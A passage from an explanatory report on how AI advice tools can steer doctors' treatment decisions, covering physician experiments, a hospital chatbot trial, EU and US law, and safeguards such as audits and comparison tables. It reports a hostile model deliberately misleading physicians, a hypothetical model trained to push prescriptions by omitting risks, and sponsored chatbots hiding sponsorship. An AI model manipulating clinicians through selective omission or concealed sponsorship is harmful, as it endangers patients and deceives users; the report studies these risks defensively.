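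The AI system used the records of similar patients to estimate the risk of death under each plan. On 6,928 past patients, its recommendations seemed better overall than the treating clinicians' decisions, but it did worse in several kinds of complicated case. Sivaraman and colleagues chose six complicated cases so that the physicians would often get poor advice. Five sepsis experts, who hadn't seen the AI's output, scored every possible plan in advance.

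Each physician got one of three forms of advice and decided one case without advice. The last column of the table shows how often physicians would have chosen a best-rated plan if they had always followed the AI's advice.

| Advice | Chose a best-rated plan | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
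| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No form of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with no advice, but physicians who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. This surprised the researchers, who had expected less directive advice to protect physicians' independent reasoning.

When physicians saw the single recommendation, they chose exactly the AI's plan in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% when they had no advice. The increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones. But when the recommendation was poor, many physicians chose a neighbouring plan, for example by accepting the advice about fluids but changing the drug, and these plans were often among the best. A few physicians wrote that disagreeing with the AI had made them think harder about the patient.

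When a list of options to avoid wrongly warned against good treatments, physicians' use of the listed plans fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. A doctor can still improve on a poor recommendation, but may not reconsider a good treatment after ruling it out early. A seller could exploit this by listing rival drugs under "avoid", with a true reason beside each one.

### Why deliberate steering may work better than accidental error

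The sepsis specialists partly corrected wrong advice, and it barely changed the primary care physicians' accuracy. The neurocritical care physicians, who were working in their own field, made harmful decisions about half the time. The most important difference is probably that Xu's and Sivaraman's teams tested systems designed to give correct advice.

When an AI system errs by accident, its mistakes tend to fall where a person has some chance of catching them. In the skin study, the AI struggled with atypical symptoms and unexpected features in the photographs, and people did better than the AI on some of those images. A system designed to steer a doctor's decision can select the errors that look most reasonable. If it is conversational, it can also respond when the doctor raises a doubt, which the sepsis system could not do when a physician preferred a different drug.

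The studies also measured different outcomes. Barrit and colleagues counted harmful decisions, so every physician who followed the model to the decision it promoted added to the total. Xu and colleagues measured accuracy, which doesn't fall when one wrong answer replaces another. If they had counted how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, the doctors might have looked less resistant.

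Experience also means different things in the two studies. Xu and colleagues compared students with practising doctors, while Barrit and colleagues compared physicians who all had expertise in the field. Knowledge may protect people a good deal at first but much less once they are specialists, because expertise helps most against plainly wrong advice. The experiments used different doctors, cases and comparisons, so nobody can say how much each of these differences contributes. Still, doctors' resistance to accidental errors in AI advice gives little reason to expect that they would resist deliberate steering.

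Outside experiments, fear of losing a malpractice suit may also lead doctors to follow AI advice they privately doubt. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that researchers found doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose such a suit.

### Influence that reaches the doctor through the patient

An AI system can change what a doctor prescribes without the doctor ever using it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, showed this in a month-long field experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. The experiment involved 179 physicians, 117 of whom saw some patients who had access to a chatbot. When a patient booked online with one of these physicians, the system randomly determined whether the patient received a link to the chatbot, which would discuss their symptoms before the appointment.

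The chatbot warned about drugs far more often than about tests. It attached a warning to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. When it discussed diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time. It usually raised these subjects itself. Patients mentioned tests in 8.5% of their messages, while the chatbot mentioned them in 58.2% of its replies.

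The physicians' decisions moved in the same direction. Access to the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of the patients with access used it. If access affected only those patients, using the chatbot reduced prescribing among them by about 27 points and increased testing by about 16.

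These decisions involved real patients, unlike those in the experiments with written cases. The effects were concentrated among physicians who described themselves as open to patients' input, and largely absent among those who stressed their own authority. Listening to patients is normally a virtue in a doctor, but here it also allowed the chatbot to influence decisions. Physicians didn't carry the change over to patients who didn't have the chatbot, and the differences disappeared as soon as the experiment ended, so the chatbot seems to have changed individual consultations rather than the physicians' general views.

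It is unclear whether patients benefited. Overprescribing is common in Chinese hospitals, so fewer prescriptions may have been an improvement, but some patients may have missed a drug they needed. Total spending didn't change. Patients with access were slightly less likely to return within two weeks, though that result was only marginally significant. In a survey that 13% of patients answered, those with access were less satisfied and less inclined to follow the physician's advice.

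Nobody set out to steer these physicians. Chen and colleagues think the pattern arose because AI developers want to avoid liability, since a bad drug recommendation could lead to a lawsuit while an unnecessary test costs the developer nothing. The experiment didn't test that explanation, but it does show that a consistent tilt in what patients read can change treatment. A company that wanted to sell a drug or a test could try to create such a tilt on purpose. The physician would hear only a patient's question or preference, would have no AI answer to check and, in this hospital, would have about nine minutes for the whole visit.

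### The cost of ignoring good advice

AI advice also prevents errors, and doctors who distrust it lose that benefit. Wu and colleagues measured this in a randomised experiment with 101 US generalist physicians. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases, which came from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. They did two cases with conventional resources only, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI.

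Specialists had already rated thousands of possible actions by how much they would help or harm the patient. By these ratings, physicians wrote better plans with access to AI than with only conventional resources. The gains were modest, and the assisted physicians still scored below many AI systems alone. Some physicians hardly used the tool, and those who did use it exchanged an average of only 1.8 rounds of messages with it.

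The physicians often left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4. If they had combined all of its suggestions with their own ideas, their plans would have scored higher than either their actual plans or the model's. The physicians therefore had useful ideas that the model missed. The study measured the quality of written plans, and better plans may not lead to better health.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of images, first alone and then with AI. After seeing the AI's diagnosis, they corrected 384 initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The AI had disagreed with the clinician's correct answer in only 13 of those 46 cases.

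When the AI disagreed with them, professors in that study accepted its diagnosis 65.8% of the time, compared with 84.0% for senior residents. But when the professors rejected the AI's advice, their final diagnosis was right in only 11 of 26 cases. Because the AI was usually right, they would have done better to accept its advice more often, though their independence would have been valuable if the AI had been designed to mislead them.

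A general warning to distrust AI would therefore do harm as well as good. Doctors need to distrust bad advice more than good advice, which is difficult when the advice leaves information out. In tests of the AI systems themselves, Wu and colleagues found that omissions accounted for more than 80% of the errors that could cause severe harm. They point out that a trusted but incomplete answer looks the same as a complete one.

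### Other experts, and what tailoring might add

Judges, financial advisers, forecasters and scientific reviewers also rely on material that AI can select for them. Chen and colleagues cite research on AI tools that assist financial analysts and legal workers, but knowing how much a tool helps someone doesn't show whether a sender could use it to steer them. The medical experiments suggest it would matter whether experts form their own view first, whether they can check the advice against what they know, and whether they ever learn that it was wrong. Forecasters eventually see whether they were right, while a judge may never find out that a summary of the case law left out an important precedent. But feedback may not be enough even for forecasters, since the doctors who watched patients recover went on believing a false classification.

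None of the experiments described here compared tailored with untailored steering of experts, for example by giving only one version of a model a file on the doctor's beliefs. Barrit and colleagues' model could respond to what each physician typed under both instructions, so comparing the two instructions doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring. The sepsis system adapted its advice to the patient, and the hospital chatbot interacted only with patients.

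The small gains from personalisation in political experiments can't fill this gap, because they are points on an agreement scale and can't simply be added to a 47-point difference in harmful decisions.

In the study by Barrit and colleagues, physicians using the hostile version of the model still avoided a harmful decision in 51% of the targeted cases. A file on each physician might have helped the model find an argument that worked in those cases, or it might have added nothing to what the conversation had already revealed.

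## Which laws and professional rules apply?

Most laws governing medical software and drug marketing regulate a message based on who paid for it, whether its claims are accurate, and what kind of product delivered it. They don't directly address steering a clinician's decisions. The EU's AI Act goes further and bans some forms of manipulation regardless of who paid.

- Paid alert: a drug company pays the maker of a health record system for an alert that suggests its kind of drug, as Purdue paid Practice Fusion.
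- Matched advertisement: a cardiologist asks an AI tool about heart failure, and a clearly labelled advertisement for a heart failure drug appears while the answer loads.
- Self-taught model: no drug company pays for anything. During training, the developer rewards its tool whenever an answer leads to a new prescription, which it takes as a sign that the answer was useful. The tool learns to push doctors towards prescribing by leaving out whichever risk each doctor worries about.

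### The EU ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. Authorities can fine a company that breaks it up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers an AI system only if all of these conditions hold:

- the system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques";
- their objective or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing that person's ability to make an informed decision;
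- the person therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
- the decision causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

Harm to a patient counts under the article even when it comes through a misled doctor. The doctor is the person whose decision the system distorts, and the patient is "another person" in the article's wording. The article doesn't require the person whose decision is distorted to be a consumer. A regulator doesn't have to wait for an injury, because likely harm is enough.

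The act doesn't define "manipulative". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) describe manipulative techniques as ones that aim to influence behaviour in ways that undermine a person's autonomy. One example is a system that uses personal data to tailor messages so persuasive that they cause significant harm. A tool that hid the blood pressure figure only from doctors who worry about blood pressure would fit this description well. If it hid the figure from everyone, a regulator would have to argue that a selection of true statements is deceptive. EU consumer law expressly covers misleading omissions, but it protects only consumers, and Article 5 of the act has no matching clause. The guidelines aren't binding (DLA Piper, 2025), so they can't settle the question.

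Lawyers also disagree about whether the ban requires intent. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads the guidelines as requiring the provider or user of the system to intend significant harm. That is hard to reconcile with the act, which covers techniques whose *effect* is to distort behaviour. Recital 29, part of the act's explanation of its provisions, states that intent to cause significant harm isn't necessary. The word "purposefully" is still hard to apply to the self-taught model, since nobody designed it to manipulate. But under the guidelines, a system that learns manipulative techniques in training, for instance by gaming human feedback, can still come under the ban.

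For professionals, the hardest condition to prove is probably that the tool impaired their ability to decide. A company would point out that a cardiologist can open the trial report and is trained to read it. A regulator could cite the experiment by Barrit and colleagues, in which hardly any of the misled physicians suspected they were being steered. The regulator would still need evidence about the particular tool, such as a comparison of its answers to different doctors.

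Proving significant harm may be difficult too. In the invented heart failure trial, the drug prevented as many hospital admissions as it caused dangerous drops in blood pressure, so the average patient may not have been worse off. A 74-year-old probably faces more danger from a fall, but the trial included hardly anyone over 70. The tool should have mentioned this gap in the evidence, which also makes the harm harder to prove.

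The AI Act's ban on manipulative AI does not cover lawful persuasion. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that a system's influence counts as distorting behaviour only if it goes beyond "lawful persuasion", which the guidelines describe as transparent and respectful of individual autonomy. An openly labelled message with accurate and relevant information should qualify, even if it appeals to emotion. Under Recital 29, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising that complies with the law, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The matched advertisement therefore falls outside the ban as long as it obeys the rules on advertising medicines.

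### Why the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities rarely helps doctors

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Doctors may be easy to steer for other reasons, such as tiredness at the end of a clinic, a question outside their field, fear of a lawsuit, or the memory of one patient who collapsed. They are also likely to be well paid and well educated, while the act's examples of a vulnerable social or economic situation include extreme poverty.

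The article doesn't cover a case just because the patient is old or disabled, since the system has to distort the behaviour of the vulnerable person or of someone in the same vulnerable group. A tool that misleads a 45-year-old doctor about a 74-year-old patient distorts the behaviour of the doctor, who isn't in the patient's group. The article could apply to a chatbot that patients use themselves, like the one in the Sichuan hospital, if it exploited elderly patients' confusion to make them ask for a drug.

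### EU rules on advertising medicines to prescribers

The EU's medicines directive (2001/83/EC) bans advertising prescription drugs to the public but lets companies advertise them to people qualified to prescribe them. EU negotiators agreed on a replacement in December 2025, but it has a long transition period, so the 2001 rules still apply.

The directive defines advertising as any form of information, canvassing or inducement "designed to promote" the prescription, supply, sale or consumption of medicines. Advertising must agree with the drug's official product information, present the drug objectively without exaggerating its properties, and not mislead. Advertising to prescribers must also include essential details from the product information. Any promotional documentation a company sends them must be accurate, current, verifiable and complete enough for them to form their own opinion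 of the drug's value.

That last requirement nearly obliges companies to inform doctors honestly. If the drug's manufacturer had written the answers that the two cardiologists read, it would have had trouble defending them, because nobody can judge the drug's value without knowing about the drops in blood pressure. The directive doesn't restrict tailoring, so a company may send different doctors different advertisements as long as each one meets the standard.

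The rules can also apply to someone with no ties to a drug company. In the *Damgaard* case (2009), about a Danish journalist who had praised a rosehip powder on a website, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that information from a fully independent third party can be advertising. A national court has to decide whether the information was designed to promote the product. The self-taught model could meet that test only if a court accepted that a training reward can make its messages "designed to promote" a product.

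Public authorities have more freedom. In a 2010 case brought by the British drug industry's association, the same court ruled that the directive's ban on offering prescribers financial inducements didn't stop public health bodies from paying doctors to prescribe particular cheaper drugs. A national health service that steers its doctors towards a drug for reasons of public health is therefore in a stronger legal position than the manufacturer, even if both use the same software.

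### Paying for a recommendation in the United States

The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully offer, pay, ask for or accept anything of value in return for business that a federal health programme pays for. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. The statute covers paying someone to recommend a drug or arrange for its purchase, as well as paying someone to prescribe it. Prosecutors could therefore use it when Purdue paid the software company Practice Fusion for a recommendation, even though the clinicians who used its software received none of the money.

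The statute applies even if the recommendation is good medicine. Several federal appeals courts have held that a payment can violate it if even one purpose of the payment is to induce such business. A sponsor can't defend a paid alert by showing that the alert followed a guideline, although prosecutors may be less interested in such a case. The statute doesn't cover drugs that only private insurers or patients pay for.

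Read literally, "recommend" could also cover an ordinary advertisement in a medical journal, but in practice federal officials look for warning signs, such as payment that depends on sales or a seller who exploits a position of medical trust. A flat fee for a labelled advertisement raises little concern, while a fee for each prescription that follows would raise much more. A tool connected to health records could make it possible to charge per prescription.

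### What drug companies may tell doctors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates manufacturers' advertisements for prescription drugs. An advertisement must summarise the drug's side effects, contraindications (reasons a patient shouldn't take it) and effectiveness. It must also have "fair balance", presenting risks with a prominence and readability reasonably comparable to those of the benefits. An advertisement that omits a material fact can be misleading even if every statement in it is true.

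A manufacturer's advertisement that promoted one daily tablet and fewer hospital stays without mentioning blood pressure would break these rules. However, very short "reminder" advertisements, which name the drug but make no claim about what it does, can leave out the risks unless the drug carries the FDA's most serious type of warning. If a reminder appears just after a cardiologist types "heart failure", the query already links the drug to that condition, so the advertisement doesn't need to make a claim.

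Under the FDA's rules, an AI tool's answer can count as promotion if a drug company writes it or controls its content. The rules don't apply when an independent developer's tool produces the same words. They also usually exclude messages that don't identify a product. Purdue's alert named no brand, so the Anti-Kickback Statute fits it better.

### Decision support that a clinician can review

The FDA also regulates medical devices, which can include software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support software. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists four criteria for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or published studies, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be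 able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't "rely primarily" on the software, in the statute's words.

The FDA relaxed its interpretation on 6 January 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency will no longer enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Previously, exempt software had to offer a list of recommendations, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Doctors often need a single answer, but a seller has an interest in presenting its own drug as the only appropriate choice.

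The two cardiologists' tool could pass the independent review test by linking to the trial, explaining how it chose its recommendation for this patient, and letting the doctors check every statement. But a doctor can review all the evidence a tool presents without discovering what it left out. The test also requires only that doctors be able to review the basis for a recommendation, even if they are too busy to do so.

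EU law has no equivalent exemption. Software is generally a medical device there if its maker intends it for treatment decisions about individual patients, although a tool that only searches the literature may not be.

### The funding label that is about to disappear

Since January 2025, the US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) has required health record software in its certification programme to carry a kind of label for its decision support. The regulation in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) lists 13 facts for tools based on published evidence and a longer set for predictive tools. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) counts 31 in the longer set. Both lists include who funded the tool's technical development. For predictive tools, the label must also cover known risks, training data and test results, and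 the developer must analyse and reduce the risks.

A funding label is relevant to a paid alert, but it was never strong protection. The developer had to provide the label only for tools it supplied as part of its certified product, so a doctor using a separate website didn't get one. Even inside the record, the software had to show it only to "a limited set of identified users", who might not include the doctor reading the alert. When Practice Fusion was running Purdue's alert, an older certification rule already required software to be able to show who had funded an alert, and it didn't prevent the scheme.

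Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that ONC's final HTI-5 rule eliminates both the label and the developer's duty to manage risks. The rule was published on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. As of early December, the requirement therefore remains formally in force for about three more weeks.

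ONC gave its reasons in the proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2025). Developers had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the labels, and it knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one. It had once estimated that better sepsis prediction alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it saw no sign of those savings. Developers also complained that competing technology companies outside the certification programme didn't face the same requirements.

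The complaint about competitors is fair and also explains why the label would have missed many AI tools. The argument from lack of evidence is less convincing, because the labels had existed for under a year when ONC proposed removing them, and hospitals rarely publish what their purchasing committees read. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and that some commenters considered those committees the label's real readers. After 28 December, a hospital that wants to know who funded a tool will have to ask for this in its contract. For decision support that the FDA doesn't review, the main remaining federal rule will be a ban on discrimination, which wouldn't cover a tool that steered every group of patients towards the same drug.

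### Sorrell v. IMS Health and the use of prescriber data

Vermont tried to restrict the profiles that make targeting possible. Under its 2007 law, pharmacies and insurers could not sell prescriber-identifying records for marketing, and drug companies could not use them for marketing, unless the prescriber consented. Researchers could still use the records, as could the state's programme for teaching doctors about cheaper drugs. Data companies, including IMS Health, and a drug industry association sued.

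In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's law by six votes to three. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, treated the sale and use of the data as speech. The law singled out one kind of message (marketing) and one kind of speaker (drug companies), so Vermont needed a strong justification. Protecting doctors' privacy wasn't enough, because the law let almost anyone else use the records. Reducing prescriptions of expensive drugs wasn't enough either, because Vermont was trying to do this by making accurate marketing less effective. Kennedy wrote that the "fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it". The dissenting justices considered the law an ordinary business regulation with a modest effect on speech.

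The ruling leaves states two options. The majority suggested that a broader privacy law, allowing the sale of such records in only a few well-justified circumstances, would have been a different case. A state could therefore try to restrict nearly all secondary uses of what doctors type into AI tools, but a law that banned only its use in drug marketing would have the same weakness as Vermont's. States can also prohibit misleading advertisements, because the US Constitution doesn't protect misleading commercial speech.

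The majority also regarded doctors as sophisticated readers who need less protection from marketing. The experiments with misleading AI advice cast some doubt on that view, but they tested harmful recommendations, whereas Vermont's law also restricted accurate marketing. To defend a ban on tailoring accurate advertisements, a state would want evidence that the tailoring itself leads doctors to treat patients worse, which no experiment has tested.

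European doctors have more control over their profiles. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets anyone object to a company's use of their personal data for direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose. The company must then stop, but doctors can only object to a profile if they know it exists.

### Professional codes and payment disclosure

Professional codes focus on gifts and contact with sales representatives. Under the American Medical Association's ethical code, doctors should decline cash from companies with an interest in their treatment decisions, and any gift given with an expectation of something in return. The main US drug industry association asks member companies to limit meals and to let doctors keep their prescribing data from sales representatives. Doctors can make that request through an opt-out scheme the American Medical Association has run since 2006.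 The European industry's code prohibits disguised promotion, which would rule out a paid alert presented as neutral advice.

These codes bind only members of the profession or the association, and an AI developer usually belongs to neither. They also assume that a doctor can recognise an inducement, such as a free dinner, and refuse it. A doctor may not notice when a free reference tool leaves out a side effect.

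The US Physician Payments Sunshine Act has a similar gap. It requires makers of drugs and devices to report what they give to physicians, some other clinicians and teaching hospitals, and the government publishes the reports in the Open Payments database. Software companies aren't on the list of recipients, so the database doesn't include Purdue's payments to Practice Fusion, although those payments influenced far more prescribing decisions than buying a physician dinner could. France's equivalent law does cover payments to publishers of prescribing software.

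### Which rules reach the three cases

| Rule | Paid alert | Matched advertisement | Self-taught model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulative AI | Only if the alert is an AI system | No, if accurate and balanced | Possibly, but hard to prove |
| EU medicines advertising rules | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| US Anti-Kickback Statute | Yes, if a federal programme pays for the drug | Unlikely with a flat fee | No |
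| FDA rules on drug promotion | Only if it identifies a product | Yes | No |
| FDA rules on devices | Usually exempt | No | Exempt if doctors can review its basis |
| US funding label, until 28 December 2026 | Yes, in certified records | No | Would show no sponsor |
| US payment disclosure | No | No | No |

The law is strongest against the paid alert, because someone paid for a recommendation. The AI Act might not cover it, though, because an alert like Purdue's follows a fixed rule that people wrote, and the act excludes software that only carries out such rules.

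The matched advertisement is legal in both places if its content is balanced, and in the United States *Sorrell* also protects the matching. Enforcement would become harder if AI wrote a new version for each doctor. US companies must send the FDA a copy of each promotional piece when they first use it. An advertiser with 100,000 versions would have to submit them all or find some other way to show that each was balanced. A regulator that read only a sample could miss the version written for doctors who worry about blood pressure.

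US law largely doesn't cover the self-taught model. The model has no sponsor for prosecutors to charge and no manufacturer behind its answers, and it can qualify for the device exemption. The Federal Trade Commission could act if the developer had advertised the tool as unbiased, since that claim would be deceptive. An injured patient could sue, but would probably start with the doctor, who signed the prescription and may not know that the tool left anything out.

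In the EU, the AI Act is the law most likely to cover this model, because the ban covers effects as well as objectives and doesn't depend on payment. New product liability rules may also help, because they treat software, including AI, as a product. Under these rules, which cover products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, a patient could claim compensation for an injury from a defective tool without proving that the developer was careless. But the rules exclude information as such, so a developer could argue that a one-sided answer is information, not a software defect.

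## Which safeguards in design and practice work?

The law leaves much steering unregulated, so safeguards depend heavily on the developers who build clinical tools and the hospitals and doctors who use them. The best-supported safeguard is keeping advertisements out of the text a model reads before it answers. Other proposals rest on small experiments, tests outside medicine, or theory.

### Controlling what the model receives

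A model's *context* is all the text it has available when it writes an answer, including the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents the system has looked up. In the experiment by Omar and colleagues, a clearly labeled advertisement in the context still shifted recommendations by 12.6 points, so labeling advertisements is no substitute for keeping them out. Shryock reports that the team wants developers and health systems to keep promotional material separate from clinical advice and to disclose when an AI system has received such material.

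Sales aims can still influence the model in other ways. A search may return a sponsored article, the operator may include a sales goal in the model's standing instructions, or the developer may have rewarded prescriptions during training. In each case, a company could truthfully say that its advertisements and answers run on separate systems. A hospital can ask for a log of the model's full input for a sample of answers. The log would show a sponsored article or a sales instruction, but not a tendency learned in training.

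The same log would show whether the model received a profile of the doctor. One proposal would let profiles affect the form of an answer but not its content. The system would first choose the facts, using the question and the patient's record but no information about the doctor. It would then rewrite them for this doctor, changing the length, vocabulary and layout, and a final check would confirm that every fact and number was still there. With this design, the two cardiologists would have received the same evidence about the 74-year-old, perhaps in different words.

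In the drug company example, this rule would prevent 12.5 of the 32.5 needless treatments per 100 patients. The other 20 would remain, because the company could still steer everyone with one policy. The political experiments suggest a smaller benefit, since personal information increased a conversation's effect by only about 5%.

A rule that every doctor should get the same facts about the same patient may be attractive mainly because outsiders can check it. Two colleagues can spot a breach by comparing screens.

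This safeguard is hard to apply strictly, though. A doctor who asks whether a drug is safe for someone who keeps falling has revealed a worry about low blood pressure, and the tool has to use that to answer. Presentation can also change what true statements convey, as Giannouris and colleagues showed with their list of ways to tilt them. The rewriting step would have to preserve exact numbers and the order of the main facts, or it could steer doctors without omitting any facts.

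### Asking for a comparison table

Users can sometimes override an operator's sales instructions with one sentence. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) reran the tests from the earlier *Ads in AI Chatbots?* on ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Each model played a booking assistant on a website with airline sponsors and helped a customer get to Mumbai. It could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one on a similar schedule for $500 to $700.

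The researchers then added one of four short instructions to the customer's message. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

| Customer's added instruction | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
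| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

Asking for a table nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations. The highest rate was 8%, for a small IBM model. An operator's standing instruction to serve only the customer lowered GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%, while the customer's request for a table lowered it to zero.

The table itself may have contributed less than the paper's title suggests. The best-performing instruction also included a rule to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and in the open models that rule alone did nearly as well. Doctors have no single criterion like price, because choosing a drug means weighing benefits, side effects, cost and the patient's wishes.

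A clinical tool that compares drugs in a table chooses which drugs and outcomes to include. A table of heart failure drugs with columns for hospital stays and tablets per day would look neutral but leave out blood pressure. A doctor can limit this by naming the columns, such as deaths, hospital admissions and serious side effects, all in absolute numbers, and the ages of the people in the trial. A hospital could make such a table the default so that tired doctors don't have to remember to ask for it.

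Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. In a separate test, the operator told the models to promote payday lenders, and the user described being in financial distress. The two OpenAI models named a lender or a payday loan in all 200 replies, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues argue that comparison won't protect someone in this position, who can't shop around, and that only safety training can. They didn't try the table instruction in this test, so their claim about comparison is untested here.

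Comparing three opioids doesn't help a patient who shouldn't take any of them, so it is plausible that every table of treatments should include a row for no drug.

### Telling the doctor about AI, sponsors and profiles

A doctor who has just typed a question into an AI tool learns nothing new from a notice that AI helped write the answer. A notice that names a sponsor is more useful, because a doctor who knows what the sponsor wants can discount the recommendation, but the notice doesn't reveal what the answer left out. A doctor who is told that the answer reflects their past questions has a reason to compare it with the answer a colleague gets.

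Clinicians need some warning. In the experiment by Barrit and colleagues, the hostile model led 190 physicians into a harmful decision, and only two of them suspected systematic steering. The best evidence that disclosure helps comes from Smith and colleagues, whose labels removed most of their chatbot's effect on beliefs. Those labels drew on the chatbot's own plan, so the result supports detailed disclosure by someone with access to the system, but gives little support to a general notice at the bottom of a screen.

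Models can't be relied on to disclose sponsorship themselves. When GPT-4o brought up a sponsored flight to a customer who had asked for another airline, it clearly disclosed the sponsorship only 29% of the time. The models that Omar and colleagues tested mentioned the drug advertisement about as rarely. The software around the model should display the notice automatically whenever sponsored material enters the context. The notice should also appear next to the answer, since the US government knew of no public evidence that anyone had opened the funding labels it required.

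### Showing the evidence against a recommendation

One way to counter omissions is to make the tool present the strongest evidence against its recommendations. The first cardiologist would then have read both that a fifth fewer patients went into hospital and that three times as many had a dangerous drop in blood pressure. In theory, this resembles adding a rival sender with the opposite aim, which pushed the drug company towards full disclosure.

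A seller required to present counter-evidence can pick a weak objection, such as the size of the tablet, so someone else has to choose the evidence. It could come from the official product information or from a second model instructed to argue against the drug. If both models are built on the same data, the second may share the first one's blind spots.

Giving doctors more to weigh doesn't automatically make them more critical. Sivaraman and colleagues expected physicians to reason more independently if they saw several options instead of one recommendation. Physicians who saw several options chose one that the AI listed 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% without advice, and they were no better at telling good lists from poor ones. One complained about "opposing recommendations with similar confidence". In the group that saw only options to avoid, 23 physicians wrote that they would rather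 know what to do.

These results favour a single recommendation with the best argument against it underneath. Sivaraman and colleagues didn't test that format, but physicians in their experiment corrected single recommendations more successfully than any other format. When the recommendation is right, though, a vivid account of a rare side effect can put a doctor off a drug that the patient needs. Giving both sides in the same units, such as patients per 100, reduces that risk.

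### Recording the doctor's judgement first

In a judgement-first workflow, the doctor enters a diagnosis or plan before seeing the tool's, to prevent anchoring. In the skin disease study, the order effect among doctors came from very small groups and made no clear difference to final accuracy. This evidence is too thin to support Columbia DBMI's claim, in its account of the study, that doctors' ability to catch AI errors "depends on thinking for themselves first".

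The workflow also creates a risk if the model can read the doctor's entry. A sycophantic model may repeat the doctor's mistake as if it were an independent conclusion, as GPT-4o often did in the study by Lopez and colleagues. If a model steers doctors, the entry would reveal exactly which belief it has to change. The software should therefore hide the entry from the model until the model has finished its answer.

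Some doctors will skip the step, as a few did in the trial of AI as a first or second opinion, and more will skip it if it takes long. The step also makes little sense for a doctor who is asking about an unfamiliar field and has no view to record. A hospital could reserve it for risky or expensive decisions and ask for only one line.

A hospital that stores the entries could also count how often doctors change their minds after reading the tool's answer, and towards which drugs. If most of the changes favour one manufacturer, the hospital has a reason to investigate, though good advice could produce the same pattern.

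### Second sources and profile resets

A second source can reveal what the first one left out if it has different interests and different information, like the insurer in the theoretical example. Two AI tools may be much less independent than they look, because they may run on the same underlying model or cite the same few articles, which a drug company's agency may have helped to place. In that case, their agreement is little better evidence than one tool's answer. A hospital pharmacist or a guideline from a body without industry funding is a better check on important decisions, but both take longer to consult than an AI tool.

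Some proposals would let doctors see, correct and delete the profile that a tool keeps on them. A cardiologist who found the entry "worries about low blood pressure" could then ask whether it had affected the tool's answers. But a system may influence people without keeping a readable profile, as o3 did when it persuaded people after asking them almost nothing.

Deleting a profile gives only brief protection if the tool can build a new one. In the earlier example, seven responses were enough to determine a consistent clinician's threshold, and a busy doctor could give that many in a morning. A settings page that asked doctors what kind of evidence they prefer would also reveal their type, much like the menus in the theory of type reporting.

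Preventing the tool from recognising individual doctors would be more effective. A hospital could send every question through its own system, which would remove the doctor's name and keep the list of who asked what. A hospital with 500 doctors would then look like a single customer to the company. The company could still learn from the questions, and doctors would lose conveniences such as a searchable history unless the hospital provided them.

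### An audit that a hospital could run

Most of these safeguards depend on a developer's word, so hospitals need a way to check. The basic method is to hold the patient's case fixed, change one thing about the user or the context, and see whether the answer changes. It could work like this:

1. Clinicians write patient cases that have several acceptable treatments, since advertisements mostly shifted choices among those. Before seeing any answers, they list the facts that a good answer should include. For the 74-year-old, these are hospital admissions, deaths, blood pressure and the lack of older people in the trial.
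2. To test advertisements, staff run each case with no advertisement, with one for a relevant drug, and with one for an unrelated product. The unrelated one shows whether any extra text changes the answer.
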